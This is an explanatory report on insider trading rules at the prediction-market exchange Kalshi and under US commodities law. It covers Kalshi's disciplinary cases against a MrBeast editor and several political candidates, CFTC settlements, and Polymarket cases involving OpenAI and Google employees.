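# Insider trading rules on Kalshi and what AI company employees know

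## Kalshi's insider trading rules and the law behind them

Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as inflation figures, elections, sports results and the release of new AI models. Its rules forbid trading by people who hold confidential information about an event or who can affect its outcome. Federal law forbids some of this conduct, on narrower grounds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives, enforces that law and supervises the exchange. The subject drew attention in early 2026 after suspiciously well-timed bets on a rival platform, Polymarket. The law firm King & Spalding recounted in *New Trick, Same Crime?* (2026) that some of these bets concerned Google and OpenAI products.

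An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who buys 1,000 Yes contracts at 30 cents each pays $300. If the event happens, the trader receives $1,000, a profit of $700 before fees. If it does not, the trader loses the $300. The $700 profit comes from the person on the other side of the trade, who bought 1,000 No contracts at 70 cents each.

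Traders set the price. The CFTC's June rule proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), contrasts this with sports betting, where the gambling company usually controls the odds. A price of 30 cents is therefore a rough estimate that the event has a 30 percent chance. A trader with private information that raises the chance to 90 percent can expect to gain 60 cents on every contract bought at 30, and the sellers can expect to lose the same amount. If ordinary users believe they are always trading against insiders, they may leave, which would reduce the market's liquidity. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) treats this as a commercial threat to the platforms.

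Kalshi has been a designated contract market, an exchange licensed by the CFTC, since 2020, according to a federal court opinion of March 9, 2026, reproduced in *2026 Membership Book FINAL* (2026). Any platform that offers event contracts to the general public as swaps or futures needs this license. In an advisory of February 25, 2026, the CFTC's enforcement division reminded such exchanges that they have their own duty to keep audit trails, monitor trading and enforce their rules. National Law Review's *Know the Outcome?* (2026) calls Kalshi a self-regulatory organization, the legal term for a body with these powers.

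Kalshi's compliance department is the authority most traders are most likely to deal with, because the exchange holds the account records and order data and the CFTC is short of staff. The CFTC ended 2025 with 21 percent fewer staff than its ten-year average, and its enforcement actions fell by nearly 80 percent, according to NPR figures reported by InGame (2026).

### What the rulebook forbids

Kalshi's Rule 5.17 contains three insider trading prohibitions, two of them in paragraph (y). That paragraph bars trading by any insider with "access to material non-public information that is the subject of an Underlying". Kalshi quoted this wording in its *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2026) against a YouTube video editor. Material nonpublic information is information that the public lacks and that would matter to someone deciding whether to trade. The underlying is the event or published figure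 that decides how the contract pays out. Kalshi need not show that the information prompted the trade, because access is enough under this wording. How far "Insider" reaches beyond employees, to a contractor or a friend, depends on how Kalshi reads the word, which the definitions in its January 2025 rulebook did not cover.

The other half of paragraph (y) covers the source agency, the body whose published information settles the contract. Its employees and affiliates may not trade the contract or attempt to, regardless of what they know. Even a receptionist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics may not trade contracts on the inflation rate. The January 2025 definitions define an "affiliate" as a person or company that controls the agency, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it, so the ban extends to parent companies and subsidiaries. An old list of source agencies published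 by Kalshi includes the Nobel Prize organization, the Supreme Court and OpenAI, which is listed for two contracts with the codes GPT5 and GPTPARAM. No OpenAI employee was allowed to trade those two contracts, including staff who knew nothing about the model.

Paragraph (z) bars decision makers, and anyone else with direct or indirect influence on the outcome, from trading, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Kalshi quotes this wording in its notice in a case about a political candidacy. Taken literally, the rule would stop voters from trading on elections they vote in. Its breadth gives Kalshi a lot of discretion, and the compliance department doesn't have to argue about whether a junior employee's influence was large enough to count.

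The rule numbers have changed over time. The old source agency list cites Rule 5.13(s) and puts all three prohibitions in one sentence. By January 2025, Rule 5.15 covered prohibited transactions and Rule 5.17 covered position limits. The 2026 notices cite Rule 5.17(y) and (z).

In 2026 Kalshi changed how it screens traders to limit insider trading. On March 23 it announced technical blocks to stop politicians from trading on their own campaigns, with similar blocks for athletes, as the law firm Venable reported in *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026). On June 9 it began requiring users to disclose their employer before they trade contracts it has flagged as high-risk, according to the Miami Herald's *Kalshi imposes stark new rule for certain traders* (2026). Kalshi flags these contracts by scoring each market, and DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Adds Employment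 Checks, New Safeguards To Fight Prediction Market Insider Trading* lists the criteria: whether the contract turns on corporate information, whether a small group could know the result early, whether it might worry regulators and whether it touches national security. A contract on an unannounced product meets the first two.

### How Kalshi disciplines a trader

Kalshi's power over its traders comes from contract, since everyone who trades there accepts the rulebook. Chapter 9 of the January 2025 edition sets out the disciplinary procedure. The exchange monitors trading and investigates, and the compliance department decides whether it has reasonable cause to believe that someone broke a rule. Rule 3.6(a) requires members to cooperate promptly and fully with an investigation, so failing to respond can be a second violation. A disciplinary panel, appointed by the board on the chief compliance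 officer's recommendation, can then judge the case, and a board committee hears appeals. The parties may also settle. The chapter also covers summary suspension, publishing the result and reporting violations to the CFTC.

Kalshi punishes traders by fining them and barring them from the exchange. In the candidacy case that the CFTC singled out in February, Kalshi made the trader surrender the $246.36 profit (disgorgement), imposed a $2,000 penalty, and suspended the trader for five years, according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026). The penalty was about eight times the profit. Kalshi cannot imprison anyone, but the file it gives the CFTC can lead to a federal case.

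### Federal law: fraud, not informed trading

Section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act, the statute that governs American derivatives markets, prohibits manipulative and deceptive devices in connection with swaps, futures and commodity sales. The CFTC implements this prohibition through Rule 180.1, which it modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, the main basis for insider trading cases involving shares. Paragraph (a)(1) of Rule 180.1 prohibits schemes to defraud, and paragraph (a)(3) prohibits any practice that operates as a fraud on another person.

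Neither paragraph mentions insider trading. It is treated as fraud under a theory called misappropriation, in which a person takes confidential information and trades on it in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted it. Most companies require employees to keep company information confidential and not to use it for personal gain. An employee who bets on it anyway has deceived the employer, and King & Spalding expects the CFTC to treat such a bet as a violation of Rule 180.1. A nondisclosure agreement can also create the duty, so the rule can apply to a former employee.

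Securities law has another route to liability that event contracts lack. A director who buys shares from the company's shareholders while hiding good news breaches a duty to them. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* points out that an event contract has no shareholders. The person on the other side of the trade is a stranger, so the wrong has to lie in how the trader treated the source of the information.

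The older reason for this approach is hedging. A grain company that knows its silos are fuller than outsiders think will sell wheat futures to protect itself against a fall in price. An airline may buy fuel contracts based on an unannounced flight schedule. Both are trading on their own material nonpublic information. A general ban on informed trading would outlaw this kind of hedging, which is one of the purposes of derivatives markets. When the CFTC adopted Rule 180.1 in 2011, it left firms free to trade on information they had obtained lawfully, and its paragraph (b) imposes no general duty to disclose that information to the other side of the trade.

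Congress added a separate provision for government information, section 4c(a)(4) of the Act, in 2010 and widened it in 2012. It prohibits federal employees, members of Congress, congressional staff and judicial personnel from trading futures, options or swaps for personal gain on nonpublic information they obtained through their positions. It also prohibits them from passing such information to others to trade on. Prosecutors don't need a confidentiality agreement, because the restriction comes with the position. The provision could cover a federal employee who tests an unreleased AI model, but it would not cover an employee of the company that built the model.

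The fraud theory is harder to apply to traders who can influence an event than to an employee who exploits an employer's secret. A candidate who bets on his own candidacy has not breached a duty of confidence to anyone. The CFTC nonetheless said such a bet "potentially" violated section 6(c)(1) and Rule 180.1, on grounds of manipulation and fraud. The victim would then have to be the trader on the other side or the market as a whole.

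Prosecutors can also use the general fraud statutes, most obviously wire fraud. An appeals court narrowed wire fraud in 2025 when it reversed the conviction of Nathan Chastain, who had traded digital collectibles on inside knowledge. According to King & Spalding, that decision requires the government to show that the information had commercial value to the business that wanted to keep it secret.

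One challenge to the CFTC's authority disputes whether some event contracts are swaps. The Act defines a swap partly as a contract that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that sports contracts qualify, while the Sixth and Ninth Circuits read the definition more narrowly. Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier charged with using classified information to trade on the fall of Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro, has argued that the Maduro contracts were not swaps. The Justice Department replied that even the narrow reading covers them because investors could have used them to hedge, InGame reported. A company's product launch has a commercial consequence almost by definition, so contracts on launches look less vulnerable to this challenge than sports contracts. In October 2026 the CFTC proposed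 a rule stating that event contracts are swaps, whatever their subject.

### Where Kalshi's rule is wider than the law

If an AI company tells its staff in writing that they may trade on its release dates, its consent may remove the breach of duty, and with it the misappropriation case under Rule 180.1. Misappropriation requires deceiving the person or company that owns the secret, and the Supreme Court reasoned in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a securities case, that someone who openly tells the source about a planned trade does not deceive it. Kalshi could still take the profit and suspend the account, because the employee still has access to the information and may still work for the source agency, and neither paragraph of Rule 5.17 makes an exception for an employer's permission.

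The company itself could argue that a trade on its own launch date is a hedge like the grain company's, but Kalshi's rule also bars that trade, both because the company has inside information and because it controls the outcome. Federal law also limits what an employer's consent can permit. An employer cannot consent to the use of a customer's or supplier's secrets, and its permission is no defense for an employee who delays a launch to win a bet.

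Polymarket's rules are closer to the federal standard. Since March 2026, they have banned trades that would violate "a preexisting duty or obligation of trust or confidence" (quoted by Venable), as well as trades by people who can influence the event. An employer's permission would seem to matter under the first ban, unlike under Kalshi's rule on access.

*When Content Becomes Confidential*, by the law firm Seward & Kissel, observes that a trader owes contractual duties to Kalshi as well as to the employer. A breach of Kalshi's terms would close the gap only if it counted as fraud in itself, which is hard to reconcile with the CFTC's description of misappropriation. That description requires a duty to the source of the information, and Kalshi is not the source of an AI company's launch date. Breaking a contract is also not ordinarily fraud. Lying to Kalshi is legally riskier, because section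 9(a)(4) of the Act makes it a crime to willfully give a registered exchange false information on a material point while the exchange carries out its official duties. Since June, Kalshi has had a question about employers that a trader might answer falsely.

### The CFTC's rulemaking in 2026

The CFTC began the year by withdrawing a 2024 proposal that would have banned whole categories of event contracts. It then took public comment until April 30 on a wide range of questions, including the core principles that bind exchanges. One of those principles allows an exchange to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. The June proposal was narrower, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) explains. It dealt with the CFTC's power to block contracts as contrary to the public interest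 if they involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or similar activities that the agency may add.

In its June proposal, the CFTC treats manipulation as a reason to reject a contract. Its factors for every listed category include potential threats to market integrity and the difficulty an exchange would have in policing the contract. These factors concern which contracts may trade and do not settle who may trade them. A contract on the release of an AI model would not ordinarily fall within the listed categories. KPMG's *Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that the agency may address the exchanges' core principles in later rules.

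The CFTC approved the final version on December 4, 2026 (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). It takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so February 2027 at the earliest. Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026) says that under the final text, a contract "involves" a listed activity only if something in that activity determines how the contract settles. Even then, the CFTC must weigh the public interest before it can prohibit the contract. A separate proposal from December 3 would restrict advertising, paid promotion and credit-card funding.

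The data reporting rule that the CFTC completed on November 23 may be more useful against insider trading. Tupikova (2026) reported in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that exchanges must collect data on their traders' identities from January 29, 2027. Investigators need a trader's name before they can check whether a winning account belongs to someone at the company in question.

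## Kalshi's published enforcement cases

Kalshi published its first two insider trading cases on February 25, 2026, one against a video editor and one against a political candidate. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* says that no licensed exchange had disciplined a trader over alleged manipulation of an event contract before then. Kalshi said that it had opened 200 investigations in the previous year and that more than a dozen had become active cases.

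### The MrBeast editor

Artem Kaptur edited videos for MrBeast, YouTube's biggest channel. In August and September 2025 he traded roughly $4,000 on Kalshi contracts about the channel and made $5,397.58 in profit. Kalshi's surveillance system flagged his account because he almost always won when he bet on outcomes with low market odds. A trader has a one in five chance of winning a fairly priced 20-cent contract, but only a one in 3,125 chance of winning five unrelated ones in a row. Other users noticed the same pattern in Kalshi's public trading data and reported it. Kalshi froze the account, and Kaptur never withdrew the profit.

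Kalshi's disciplinary committee found "reasonable cause" to conclude that Kaptur had broken both parts of Rule 5.17(y) by trading on confidential information from his job and by trading while he worked for the contracts' source agency. It also found that he had broken Rule 3.6(a) by failing to cooperate with the investigation. Neither the notice nor Kalshi's announcement identifies the confidential information, and the announcement says only that he "likely had access" to some.

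Kalshi does not explain in the notice why it treated Kaptur's employer as a source agency. The reason is probably that a contract on what MrBeast will say in his next video is settled by the video itself, which his company publishes. A contract on the number of views would fit this explanation less well, since YouTube publishes that figure. The classification helped Kalshi because it meant Kaptur had broken the rule even if he had never seen the footage.

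The committee suspended Kaptur for two years and ordered him to pay back his profit plus a $15,000 fine, $20,397.58 in total. His employer, Beast Industries, fired him the following week (Pollard, 2026, *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee*). The company's chief executive, Jeff Housenbold, said he had acted several months earlier to bar employees from such trading.

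### How much the fine deters

Suppose another trader is certain to make the same profit and will face the same penalty if Kalshi finds out. If Kalshi misses the trade, the trader keeps $5,397.58. If Kalshi catches it, the trader gives up the profit and loses a further $15,000. Where p is the chance of getting caught, the expected result is:

(1 − p) × $5,397.58 − p × $15,000

This is zero when p is 5,397.58 divided by 20,397.58, or about 26 percent. Counting money alone, the trade pays if the chance of getting caught is lower than that. The threshold is lower for a trader whose information might be wrong, because the expected gain is smaller.

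Nobody knows the chance of being caught, because undetected trades produce no cases to count. The chance also depends on how the person trades. Kaptur's long run of wins exposed him, while a single well-timed bet would have looked much more like luck.

The calculation also assumes that the trader pays the fine. Kalshi can take the profit from a frozen account, but it may struggle to collect the rest. In August 2026 it told Fortune what it would do with money from another case "if monetary penalties are recovered", as Hong (2026) paraphrased it in *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*. A trader who expects to lose only the frozen profit has no financial reason to avoid the trade.

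Dismissal affects the threshold far more than the fine does. If losing the job costs the trader an assumed $50,000 in pay, the threshold drops from 26 percent to under 8 percent. Prosecution could add a prison sentence, though probably not for a trade as small as Kaptur's. The two people whom federal prosecutors charged over Polymarket bets in spring 2026 allegedly made more than $400,000 and $1.2 million, according to ABC News' *Kalshi says it's introducing new security measures to combat insider trading* (2026).

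### Candidates who bet on themselves

Most of the traders Kalshi has named bet on events they could influence and did not use an employer's secret. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) calls this structural risk, as opposed to the informational risk in Kaptur's case.

Kyle Langford, the candidate in the February announcement, bet about $200 on his own run for governor of California and posted a video about it. Kalshi's staff saw the video in May 2025 and froze his account. He admitted the same day that he knew the trades broke the rules.

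Kalshi published three more candidate cases on April 22, 2026. In November 2025, Mark Moran placed ten orders in a market on who would run for public office that year, where he was a listed name. He announced a run for the US Senate in Virginia on January 21, 2026. Six days later he traded twice in the market on the Democratic nomination and promoted that market on social media. Kalshi says he admitted the violation by phone the next day, then refused to settle and stopped replying.

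The Washington Examiner's *Kalshi cracks down on candidates abusing platform as Pritzker targets insider trading* reports that Moran said he made the bet deliberately to test Kalshi. He has also filed a lawsuit. The Stochastic Parrot's *Kalshi Says Cooperation Pays Off* (2026) reports that the suit includes a letter from the week when Kalshi says he stopped communicating. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run news site, so its account needs confirmation.

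The other two candidates, Matt Klein and Ezekiel Enriquez, cooperated and settled, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Kalshi said Moran's penalty was heavier because he refused to accept responsibility. It also said it had not referred any of the three cases to the CFTC or the Justice Department. On August 31, Kalshi announced cases against three more candidates, and on360.ca listed their penalties.

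| Candidate | Race | Amount traded | To pay | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Langford | Governor, California | About $200 | $2,246.36 | 5 years |
| Matt Klein | US House, Minnesota | Under $100 | $539.85 | 5 years |
| Ezekiel Enriquez | US House, Texas | Under $100 | $784.20 | 5 years |
| Mark Moran | US Senate, Virginia | Not stated | $6,229.30 plus any profit | 5 years |
| Laurie Buckhout | US House, North Carolina | Under $1,000 | $2,589.96 | 3 years |
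| Ben Midgley | Governor, Maine | Under $1,000 | $5,434.30 | 3 years |
| Stephen Cloobeck | Governor, California | About $10,000 | $31,770 | 3 years |

The lengths of the suspensions are hard to reconcile. Klein cooperated over a bet of less than $100 and was suspended for five years. Cloobeck bet about a hundred times as much and received three years. Kaptur, who did not cooperate and traded on his employer's secrets, received two. Kalshi warned in February that its first penalties did not indicate future ones.

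### The CFTC's advisory and its own cases

The CFTC's enforcement division issued its advisory on the same day as Kalshi's first two notices. The division summarized both cases and said that the agency has full authority to police illegal trading on prediction markets, even where an exchange has already acted. It treated Kaptur's conduct as potential misappropriation under Rule 180.1. Willkie Farr & Gallagher considered Kaptur's case the more familiar of the two. The division cited an earlier case, *CFTC v. Clark*, in which an energy company employee shared the company's confidential trading information so that others could profit. It also listed wash sales, prearranged trades and disruptive trading among the practices the agency could pursue. Front Office Sports noted that the CFTC did not say whether it would take further action against Kaptur or Langford.

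That summer the CFTC took up two cases from Kalshi. One concerned Gabriel Perez, who operated the White House teleprompter and bet on which words President Trump would use in speeches. In July, Kalshi said a federally employed teleprompter operator appeared to have made about $90,000, according to Law360's *Kalshi Says Gov't Employee Traded On Trump Speeches*. The White House put Perez on unpaid leave, according to CBS News' *Ex-White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for insider bets*, and he left the job on July 29.

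On August 28 the CFTC announced that Perez would pay $172,000 to settle its charges. He would give up his winnings, which turned out to exceed $100,000, and pay a $65,000 penalty, according to ABC News' *Ex-White House teleprompter operator to pay $172,000 to settle CFTC probe* (2026). The agency found that he had misappropriated information from his federal job in breach of a duty of trust. 650 KENI's *Trump Teleprompter Operator Fined $172k For Kalshi Bets* (2026) reported that he was also banned from prediction markets for three years.

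Financially, this settlement deters less than Kalshi's penalty against Kaptur. Perez won about $107,000, which is the $172,000 total minus the penalty. By the same arithmetic as before, his trades would have been profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught was above about 62 percent. Losing his White House job probably hurt him more than the financial penalty.

The second case concerned George Santos, a former member of Congress, who traded between February 2 and February 25 on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026) describes how he made public statements about his plans, some of them false or misleading, to move the price of the contracts he intended to buy. He made a profit of $17,839.57. Kalshi banned him permanently, the first such ban, and imposed a penalty of $71,356, four times the profit.

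The CFTC's settlement with Santos was milder. He had to surrender $17,569.98, pay a $17,500 penalty and stay out of trading for three years, MoFo reported. The CFTC charged him with manipulation because the plans he traded on were his own. According to Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading*, a member of his staff who learned of the canceled flight and traded on it could have faced an insider trading charge instead, since the staffer might have owed Santos a duty of confidence.

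### Screening and surveillance

On June 9, Kalshi announced controls based on the first report of its Surveillance Audit Committee, an outside body it set up in February. Kalshi lists product releases among the corporate events that raise a market's risk score. It also scores "non-traditional insider risk", the risk from people who hold confidential information but have no legal duty to protect it, and so normally fall outside misappropriation law. Kalshi may refuse to list a minor market with a high risk score.

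Kalshi says that asking traders in high-scoring markets about their employers lets it identify "presumptive insiders" and stop them before they trade. In the Associated Press article *Kalshi to collect employment info from customers trading in some high-risk markets*, Sweet (2026) reported that presumptive insiders would be barred, but also that Kalshi would use the employment information only if it saw suspicious activity. If Kalshi looks at the answers only after an alert, they mainly help investigators and do little to stop a first trade. Kalshi calls the measure employment verification, but its announcement does not explain how it would check whether answers are true.

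The June changes also added a reporting tool to every market and a separate channel for whistleblowers. Kalshi's surveillance team watches the reports around the clock. In August the exchange added surveillance technology from Nasdaq (Dawson, 2026, *Kalshi enhances market oversight with Nasdaq Market Surveillance*).

Kalshi gave these figures for the first quarter of 2026:

- more than 150 investigations
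- more than 100 potential insider trades blocked by new screening tools
- more than 20 referrals to law enforcement
- 5 disciplinary actions

Kalshi opened about 75% as many investigations in that quarter as in the whole year before its February announcement. It disciplined roughly one trader for every 30 investigations, though some were probably still open. The figures predate the June employment checks, so they cannot show whether the checks work.

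Later in the year Lisa Pinheiro of the consulting firm Analysis Group and Daniel Taylor of the Wharton School reviewed more than 500 million trades and nearly 900,000 surveillance alerts for Kalshi. They found that markets with about 98 percent of trading volume offered little opportunity for early access to confidential information. Kalshi agreed in November to adjust its alert thresholds to give riskier markets more attention, according to Analysis Group's *Kalshi Adopts Surveillance Recommendations from Independent Committee* (2026). The 98 percent figure is reassuring about the exchange as a whole, but it is weak evidence of how common insider trading is in the markets with the remaining 2 percent of volume.

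### Whether Kalshi can police itself

Kalshi earns fees from trading, chooses which markets to list, investigates its own customers and sets their fines. It therefore has a financial reason to list popular markets that insiders can exploit and to be lenient with customers who trade a lot. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it does either, because it keeps investigations confidential until it closes them. Beast Industries, whose employee committed a violation, called on Kalshi and other exchanges to share their findings more openly.

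The early fines were also small, and Kalshi was slow to make the cases public. Next Event Horizon's *Kalshi Banned A Politician Who Bet On Himself* welcomed the action against Langford but complained about how Kalshi handled the case. Its writer had reported Langford's bet nine months before Kalshi announced the penalty. Kalshi had frozen Langford's account at the start, so he could not keep trading during the delay, but other traders waited most of a year to learn the penalty for such a bet.

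Kalshi replies that no financial exchange is immune from bad actors and that it punishes any trade that breaks its rules, however small. It promised to donate the February fines to a nonprofit that educates consumers about derivatives, so it would not profit from them. In August it told Fortune it would try to reimburse the traders affected by Santos's conduct. It also says it reports all trades to the CFTC every day. *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argued in October that transparent trading helps expose insiders.

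The Kaptur case supports Mansour's point, since users spotted the trades in public data. Daily reports also let the CFTC check Kalshi's work, if the agency has the staff to read them. Donating fines does not remove the conflict of interest created by trading fees. The outside committee helps more, but Kalshi created it and decides whether to adopt its recommendations.

### Cases against AI company employees

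None of the nine disciplined traders named above worked for an AI company. Eight were current or former politicians or candidates, and Kaptur was the only one punished for trading on an employer's information.

Kalshi's file numbers make it unlikely that an AI case went unnoticed before August. Kaptur's case is number 1 and Santos's is number 6, and the four other traders from February and April fit the numbers between. The August announcement also covered one other trader, who received a shorter suspension than the three candidates. Investigations reported since then have concerned politics. Mueller (2026), in *More Kalshi politician bans could be coming*, described inquiries into other political figures in September. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) reported that in October Kalshi was examining bets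 on the next White House press secretary. An open investigation of an AI company employee would not yet be public.

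## Polymarket cases involving OpenAI and Google employees

The best-known accusations that technology workers bet on their employers' secrets involve Polymarket, a Kalshi rival. OpenAI dismissed an employee over such bets, and federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer. The Google bets were on celebrity search rankings, and OpenAI has not said what its employee bet on, so neither is a confirmed case of an insider betting on an AI model.

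### How Polymarket differs from Kalshi

Polymarket has two platforms. The main one operates offshore, takes cryptocurrency and is closed to people in the United States. Adventure One QSS, a company ostensibly based in Panama, administers it, while Polymarket's headquarters are in New York, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). Customers suing Polymarket allege in a *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that a company called Blockratize has run it from New York since 2020. The location matters because American law has limited reach over trades made abroad.

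The other platform, Polymarket US, serves American customers under CFTC supervision, as Kalshi does. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin listed both companies among the licensed exchanges and brokers that Wisconsin sued in April 2026. The Google engineer and the suspicious accounts that bet on OpenAI used the offshore platform.

Polymarket records its trades on Polygon, a blockchain, or shared ledger, that anyone can read. Each trader appears there as a wallet, an account identified by a string of characters instead of a name. Anyone can see when a wallet first traded, what it bought, how much it paid and where it sent its winnings. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* explains that the trail often stops at a company that holds money for thousands of customers at once. Investigators then need a subpoena to learn which customer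 received the money.

Kalshi knows its customers' names and, since June 2026, has asked about their employers in riskier markets, but outsiders cannot trace a customer's money. They can do so on Polymarket's offshore platform, but users there do not have to identify themselves, so even Polymarket may not know whose money it is. Polymarket may still hold login records that the public cannot see.

An OpenAI engineer who has promised to keep a launch date secret would break Polymarket's March 2026 insider trading rules by betting on that date. Enforcement is harder than on Kalshi because a trader whose account Polymarket closes can open a new, anonymous wallet. The rules don't apply to the cases described here, which all involve earlier trades and depend instead on employers' policies and federal law.

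The rules were a change of direction for Polymarket. Its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, had told 60 Minutes that people "having an edge to the market is a good thing", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

### Bets on OpenAI's launches

In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, The Information reported. The Verge had reported on December 5 that the model would probably come out the following week, so a reader of technology news could have made the same bet.

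In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee after investigating the person's activity on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, had told staff earlier that year that the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". Wired described this as the first confirmed dismissal of its kind at a large technology company. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of the Wired report.

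OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the employee was behind the GPT-5.2 bets, how much money was involved, or whether some of the bets were on Kalshi. The dismissal is still better evidence of insider trading than anything on the blockchain, because OpenAI knew whom it was investigating and what that person had access to. But an employer can fire someone on much weaker proof than a criminal court requires.

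Wired also reported that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, had analyzed bets on OpenAI made since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades, based on factors such as account age, trading history and bet size. The bets concerned the release dates of products including Sora, GPT-5 and OpenAI's web browser, and whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive.

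In the 40 hours before the browser launch, 13 wallets that had never traded before bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. In another case, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, a new wallet bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never bet again.

An insider has good reasons to behave this way. A new wallet has no history that might reveal its owner, and betting just before the launch leaves the company less time to change its plans. An insider who knows only one secret may have no reason to bet again.

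Honest traders can also produce this pattern. News of an imminent launch attracts new customers, and some of them will guess right. Suppose 130 new wallets spread their bets evenly over ten possible launch dates. If the launch falls on one of those dates, 13 wallets win without any leak. An analyst judging the browser cluster would need to know how many new wallets bet on the wrong outcome. The cluster's 13 wallets might also belong to one person, or to one insider and several friends. Altman's possible return was already in the news when the lone wallet bet on it.

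### The charges against Michele Spagnuolo

Every December, Google publishes Year in Search, a list of the year's top trending searches. In October 2025, Polymarket opened markets on the upcoming list, including one on who would be the most-searched person. Prosecutors allege that Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, looked up the answers in the company's internal data and bet on them from an account called AlphaRaccoon.

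He allegedly found the data with an internal tool that displayed "Google Confidential" in red. According to Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited*, the government says he checked the data at least twice and traded shortly afterward each time. He first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then switched to the singer d4vd when Google's data changed. Entrepreneur reported that his most lucrative bet was $381 on d4vd, placed three hours after he looked at the data, when Polymarket's odds gave the singer almost no chance. At an illustrative price of half a cent per contract, $381 would buy 76,200 contracts and pay $76,200.

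Most of his money must have gone on more likely outcomes. Between October 15 and December 4, the account staked about $2,754,092 and made roughly $1.2 million, according to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. If nearly all the bets won, he paid about 70 cents on average for each dollar he got back. Inside information is valuable even when the market already favors the correct outcome, because a trader who is sure of the result can safely bet far more.

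Prosecutors also allege that he tried to hide the money. After the markets settled, the account sent about 5.045 million USDC.e, digital tokens worth about a dollar each, to another wallet. He then allegedly exchanged cryptocurrency and used a service that advertises privacy protection, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026). When people online began to suspect that AlphaRaccoon worked at Google, he allegedly removed the username.

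The FBI and the U.S. Attorney's Office announced the case on May 27, 2026. Spagnuolo appeared in court in New York that day without entering a plea, Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026) reported, and the court released him on a $2.25 million bond. Google placed him on leave. He faces three charges:

| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum sentence | Main defense argument |
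|---|---|---|---|
| Commodities fraud | He traded swaps on confidential information in breach of a duty | 10 years | The contracts were not swaps |
| Wire fraud | He schemed to take property, here information of commercial value to Google | 20 years | The information had no commercial value |
| Money laundering | He moved the proceeds of wire fraud in order to disguise them | 20 years | There was no wire fraud |

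He allegedly breached his duty to Google. He had certified that he understood its confidentiality and ethics policies, which makes it hard for him to argue that he didn't know the data was secret.

The CFTC filed a civil suit against him the same day, alleging a breach of Rule 180.1, its antifraud rule. It is asking the court to make him give up the profit, compensate victims and pay a penalty, and to ban him from trading. The agency has a lower burden of proof than the prosecutors, but it too must show that the Year in Search contracts fall under the Commodity Exchange Act.

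### Spagnuolo's motion to dismiss

On September 2, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that the contracts were not swaps, that American law does not cover his conduct, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. Wired reported that he did not outright deny making money from Google's internal information.

To defeat the whole case, Spagnuolo must either persuade the court that American law does not reach his conduct or win two separate arguments. The first, that the contracts were not swaps, could defeat the commodities fraud charge and the CFTC's suit but not the wire fraud charge. The second, that the information had no commercial value, would defeat the wire fraud and money laundering charges but not the commodities fraud charge.

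His lawyers say the government's reading of "swap" would lead to "absurd results" by turning a charity raffle or a local Ping-Pong match into a financial instrument. Todd Phillips, an expert on financial regulation, told Wired that the states suing prediction markets make essentially the same argument and that it will probably reach the Supreme Court.

The argument is stronger for Year in Search than for many other contracts, because the economic consequences that a swap requires are harder to find. Sidley notes that the fall of Venezuela's president could move oil prices, whereas Google's rankings seem mainly to affect Google's own revenue. Google may earn more by keeping the results secret and coordinating the announcement, but it is not obvious that its revenue depends on whether d4vd or Kendrick Lamar comes first.

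The foreign conduct argument starts from the facts that Spagnuolo is an Italian citizen, was living in Zurich when he traded, and used Polymarket's offshore platform. The Act's swap provisions apply abroad mainly where the activity has a "direct and significant" connection with, or effect on, American commerce. Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin (2026) call the limited reach of American law a threshold issue for such cases. Prosecutors can point to Google and to Polymarket's New York headquarters, but Debevoise found few specific facts in the criminal complaint that tied Spagnuolo's own conduct to the United States. If he wins on this point, staff at American companies' foreign offices could bet on an offshore platform with much less fear of American prosecution, though their employers could still fire them.

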